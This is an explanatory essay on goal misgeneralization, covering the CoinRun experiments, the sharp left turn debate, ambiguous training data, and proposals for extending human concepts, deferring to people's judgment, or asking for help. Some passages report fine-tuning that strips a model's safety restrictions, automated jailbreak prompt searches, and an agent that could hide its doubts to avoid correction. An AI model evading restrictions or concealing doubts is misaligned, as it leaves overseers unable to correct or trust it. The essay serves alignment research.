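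In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. Langosco and colleagues mainly used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing one route. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, but in the test levels it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

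The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills after a shift but earns little reward because it behaves as if it had another goal. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same place in every training level.

The agent often picked up the coin anyway, because it was in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a rerun with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving right when it missed one. The 59% therefore reflects where the coins were placed more than what the agent had learned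 to pursue.

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent ran past the coin much less often in the test, and a larger share helped further. An agent that ignored the coin and missed it in 41% of those levels, as in the rerun, would lose less than 1% of the total reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent that had seen such coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

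Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment was less encouraging. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese's position vary within a region around the corner, but the agent continued to rely on location until this region was quite large.

To find out which wrong goal the CoinRun agent had learned, the researchers also let it walk through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

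To distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues estimate the probability that an agent is pursuing some goal rather than following a fixed routine without one. In a small grid world, this probability was 99.99% for an agent that reliably walked to the goal's old position, and 7% for one that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The method needs a prior probability for every possible goal, which makes it impractical in large environments.

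### What the world corrects

The agent's skills carried over because training had tested them. Jumping over lava is necessary both for getting the coin and for reaching the end, so a bad jump reduced the agent's reward whichever goal it was pursuing. The levels were varied enough to expose many kinds of bad jump, but the two goals led to the same behavior in all of them.

This asymmetry continues after training if the agent can still learn from what it observes. If it expects a ledge to hold and the ledge collapses, it has evidence that its belief was wrong. But if it runs past a coin when nobody is giving out rewards any more, everything happens as it expected, so it gets no evidence that its goal was wrong, even if it knows exactly where the coin is. Two goals that agree on all the training data remain equally supported until somebody supplies a case where they differ and indicates which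 outcome was wanted.

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers meant "yellow things" or "lines", which the agent couldn't learn however much it explored the maze.

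The training data leaves the agent's beliefs about situations it has never met just as undetermined as its goals, as the example of green and grue emeralds showed. Beliefs and goals differ only once the agent reaches D', where it gets evidence about facts without anyone having to arrange it, although that evidence may come too late if the first error is fatal.

### Do skills extend further than aims?

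In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, but that their alignment (the match between their aims and the intended ones) will not extend to those domains. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".

The argument is that a varied world leaves few ways to be good at predicting and planning, because errors show up as failures. Training therefore tends to produce skills that work in other places too. Many different aims, by contrast, lead to the same behaviour in training, and several may be as simple as the intended one. Langosco and colleagues add that a substitute goal can be easier to learn because it uses simpler features or offers more frequent progress. They trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce. When they made keys plentiful, it went out of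 its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. They also compare this with evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about things like food and love. (Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn.)

Beren Millidge has defended the opposite view, that alignment probably extends further than skills do. The argument is that human preferences are fairly simple to learn and common in the data. People write so often about what they approve of, regret and forbid that a language model can learn a great deal about their preferences before anyone trains it to be helpful. Many of these preferences also apply far beyond the situations people wrote about. For example, someone who objects to being cheated by a shopkeeper will also object to being cheated by a machine.

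According to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, optimists argue that a robust motivation to be obedient or harmless can guide an AI in many different situations, while pessimists ask whether the AI has such a motivation in the first place. The essay attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AI systems will act and how closely people will supervise them, and it mostly sides with the pessimists.

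The pessimists are right that a model can represent what people want and still act on something else, just as an agent can detect a coin and run past it. But if the intended aim is already easy for a model to represent, a few well-chosen examples may be enough to select it, and the CoinRun result with 2% of the levels supports this. The optimistic argument is therefore strongest where people can create situations in which the candidate aims lead to different behaviour. Some of these situations are very hard to create. For example, people can't fully test how a system would use irrevocable power without giving it that power.

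### Training data that fit two rules

A 2025 experiment made the ambiguity exact by training small neural networks on examples that fit two different algebraic rules. Each rule combines any two elements of a set into a third. In one case, each element was a number from 0 to 47 paired with an on/off switch. The first rule adds the numbers, wrapping around to 0 after 47, and turns the resulting switch on if exactly one of the original switches was on. The second rule does the same, but adds another 24 if the first element's switch is on and the second element's number is odd.

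These two rules agree on three quarters of all pairs. Training on only those pairs produced networks that followed the first rule on the remaining quarter, but none that followed the second. The first rule is arguably simpler, since its answer doesn't depend on the order of the two elements.

Other pairs of rules gave less predictable results. In one, the first rule combined any two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, and the second was a variant that gave the same result for 55% of those pairs. The experimenters trained 100 networks on the pairs where the two rules agreed, changing only the random starting weights. About 4% of the networks learned the first rule in full and 6% learned the second, while the rest mostly memorized their training pairs. With four objects and 10,000 networks, 6.5% learned the first rule, 0.5% learned its variant and 93% learned neither.

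So networks with the same design and training data can all be right on the training pairs and still follow different rules elsewhere, because they started from different random weights. The experimenters looked for a measure of simplicity that would predict which rule a network learned. Networks that followed the more common rule tended to have smaller weights, lower training loss and lower estimated complexity. These measures rose and fell together, so the experiment could not show which of them mattered. The experimenters also found no measure of the rules themselves that always predicted which rule would be more common. The networks had only one hidden layer, and most failed to learn either rule, so they are only partly comparable to the CoinRun agent.

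The same kind of problem arises in language. A model that puts verbs into the present tense can make each verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. "The key to the door opens" fits both rules, but "the key to the doors opens" fits only the first. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes models trained on sentences that fit both rules and tested on sentences where the rules give different results. The diversity of the training sentences strongly affected how the models generalized and how stable their training was.

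Ambiguous data can also undo a rule a network has already learned. In the algebra experiment, some networks first trained on an unambiguous sample and learned the rule for combining rearrangements of five objects. The experimenters then continued training them on only the pairs for which that rule and its variant gave the same answer. In 7% of cases, the network partly lost the original rule while still getting every remaining training pair right.

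Something similar happens when developers fine-tune a language model, or train it further on a narrower task. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, cite a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples left a safe model poorly restricted. Harmless examples had similar effects, so a developer who trains a model on an ordinary task can change how it answers unrelated dangerous requests. Spelda and Stritecky also cite Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning changes the underlying model only mildly and that a little further training can bring restricted abilities back. This is evidence for the pessimistic side, because the abilities lasted better than the restrictions on using them.

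### Extending human concepts to new situations

One response, which its supporters call value generalization, is to make extending concepts the main skill that an AI system has to learn. They observe that goals refer to concepts in a model of the world. "Prevent human suffering", for example, mentions humans and suffering, and nobody can define either in terms of atoms. If the system adopts a new model of the world, or encounters something like an imperfect computer copy of a person, the old instruction no longer has a definite meaning. The system then has to extend the concepts to the new model or case as sensibly as a thoughtful person would.

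Supporters consider this skill necessary because an AI that pursues a goal hard will look for unusual ways to achieve it. A stated goal is most likely to differ from the intended one in unusual situations. The AI's own search therefore helps produce the distribution shift, and a goal that worked well in ordinary situations can fail because the AI pursues it so effectively.

Human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, since somebody has to decide what counts as informed and uncoerced feedback. A parent would want to hear "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" if it were true and the system hadn't caused the danger, even though it sounds like coercion. An AI restricted to narrow questions or low-impact tasks needs less of this skill, but it is also less useful.

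This approach assumes that some extensions of a concept are clearly better than others even without a formal definition, and that a system can learn to recognize them. That is plausible in many cases, but less so where people have no settled answer, such as about the interests of a mind made by merging several people. Two systems could agree with every present human judgment and still treat such a mind differently, and no existing judgment would show which was right.

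### Letting people judge the hypotheses

Another response leaves the extrapolation to people. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version of a proposal by Paul Christiano with an example about classifying photographs of dogs. Every husky in the training set is standing on snow, but some in the new data are on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "it's a husky if the bottom of the picture is white" fit the training labels equally well, but people find the first far more plausible, even if they have never learned to recognize a husky.

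The method searches for a set of written instructions z that makes the following total as large as possible:

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions. P(y | x, z) is the probability that people following them would give photograph x the label y, and the sum covers the labelled photographs from D. Since people can't assess every candidate, models learn to imitate their judgments during the search. As the search moves to new kinds of instructions, people provide new judgments and the models train on those too. Finally, people use the best instructions to label a sample of photographs from D', and a model learns to imitate these labels. Every model therefore has human examples from the distribution it works on.

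Suppose people consider the description of the dog a thousand times as plausible as the rule about snow. If both fit the labels equally well, the description scores higher. But if the rule about snow makes the correct label twice as probable as the description does on each of ten photographs, this multiplies the rule's relative score by 1,024 and cancels the description's advantage. People's sense of plausibility therefore decides between explanations that fit equally well, but it may not outweigh a misleading feature that predicts the training labels better.

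The method assumes that people can understand the instructions and that their expectations are a good guide to D'. Text may be a poor way to convey what a vision model knows, let alone what a model knows about how proteins fold. The instructions could instead include a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. But a note that calls a snow detector a "husky detector" fits the training data as well as a correct one, so people would have to notice that the network's structure doesn't match the note. *Imitative Generalisation* calls the scheme more a research proposal than an algorithm. The scheme also can't help when people have no relevant expectations. They would probably guess that a game is about collecting coins, but they might disagree about the yellow gem and the red line as much as any group of networks would.

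### Acting cautiously or asking

A third line of research starts from the fact that no amount of training will cover every situation. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and then finds a vase in the way. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. The robot should notice that it is uncertain, and either ask for help or do something safe, such as staying still, until help arrives. A classifier can also abstain when it is uncertain, but an agent has to decide what to do while it waits.

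Noticing the uncertainty is difficult. When researchers added a mentor to CoinRun and the maze, sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs failed to recognize when the agent needed help. One likely reason is that a coin in the middle of a level looks much like any other coin, and only its relation to the goal has changed. A simple rule worked better, in which the agent asked for help if it had spent a while on a level without solving it. This rule works because running past a coin does no lasting harm, but it would come too late for the robot that had already broken the vase.

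Asking for help also has theoretical guarantees. One algorithm can ask a mentor for help in an unfamiliar environment where some mistakes are irreversible. Over time, its performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero. Another algorithm works without a mentor, but it needs stronger assumptions and a fallback action that is certain to avoid catastrophe. These results depend on someone knowing what help to give or which action is safe.

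A much simpler measure is to tell language-model agents that they can quit, and should do so if they can't rule out harmful consequences. In one set of tests, this raised their average safety score by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. But an agent has to recognize a possible harm before it can decide to quit. An agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal may have no reason to ask for help, and one that would rather avoid correction could hide its doubts. Supporters of this approach reply that they intend caution to be part of the training that shapes an agent's aims, not a way to catch an agent whose aims are already wrong.

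### Can a mistake bound show that alignment is unpredictable?

All these responses assume that people can learn something in advance about how a system will behave. Spelda and Stritecky argue that this may be computationally intractable for language models. They treat writing a response as a series of yes-or-no predictions about whether each token (a word or part of a word) belongs to the safest response. Each wrong prediction counts as a mistake, as in the earlier bounds for learners that receive corrections. The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the smallest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee for that class.

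In *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017), Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved that even estimating this dimension to within a certain constant factor takes more than polynomial time, given a table of all the rules and inputs. Their proof relied on an unproved assumption about how hard a logic problem is. Spelda and Stritecky treat each safe response as a rule and conclude that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes a model will make when it receives a request it should refuse. They consider this partly good news because attackers would face the same obstacle.

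The theorem assumes a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results based on it survive in a slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis. The paper doesn't cover the Littlestone dimension, but its method seems to apply. Manurangsi and Rubinstein turn a logic problem with n variables into a table of size roughly 2^√n. If the logic problem still takes nearly exponential time, even for algorithms that use randomness, estimating the dimension still takes more than polynomial time. *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) also derives stronger hardness results from a problem about finding densely connected groups in a network. The refutation therefore probably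 weakens Spelda and Stritecky's argument only slightly, but the argument has more serious problems.

The theorem shows that no efficient method works for every table, but a particular model's safe responses may form an easy one. For any finite table, the dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. This is the halving method's bound, and it gives a useful upper limit that is easy to compute. Manurangsi and Rubinstein warn that their result doesn't make any particular application intractable, and they leave open whether an efficient learner could do nearly as well as the best possible one.

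Spelda and Stritecky also miscalculate the dimension in their example. They choose a safe sentence of 13 tokens and give it a mistake bound of 13. But if a class contains only one response, a learner that knows the class makes no mistakes, however long the response is. A dimension of 13 requires at least 2^13, or 8,192, different responses.

Spelda and Stritecky take from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper the claim that no efficient learner can commit to a concrete mistake bound. This is true only of the best possible bound. The halving method commits to a concrete bound, and it is efficient when the whole table is available. In another test, Spelda and Stritecky gave GPT-4o the hint that an efficient learner *can* commit to a concrete bound, and its reply was that this doesn't require knowing the Littlestone dimension. They counted the reply as a failure of alignment, but taken literally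 it is correct.

Their remaining tests are no more informative. They attached the paper to the request, told the models which section contained the answer, and correctly predicted that the responses would begin with the chosen sentence. This shows that the models can find and repeat a sentence in a document, but it doesn't test whether the hardness of computing a dimension makes their behaviour unpredictable. Attackers don't need to compute the dimension, only to find a prompt that works. Spelda and Stritecky cite automated searches that find such prompts, some of which work on several models.

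The more basic problem is that a mistake bound applies to a learner that somebody corrects after every prediction. When a language model answers a dangerous request, nobody tells it after each token what the safest response would have been. So even knowing the dimension exactly wouldn't let us predict what the model will write.

We can learn more by testing the model on a random sample of requests, as with the ARC-AGI-3 environments, and this doesn't require calculating a Littlestone dimension. But in CoinRun, testing an agent on a random sample of levels with the coin at the end would not have revealed whether it ignored coins.
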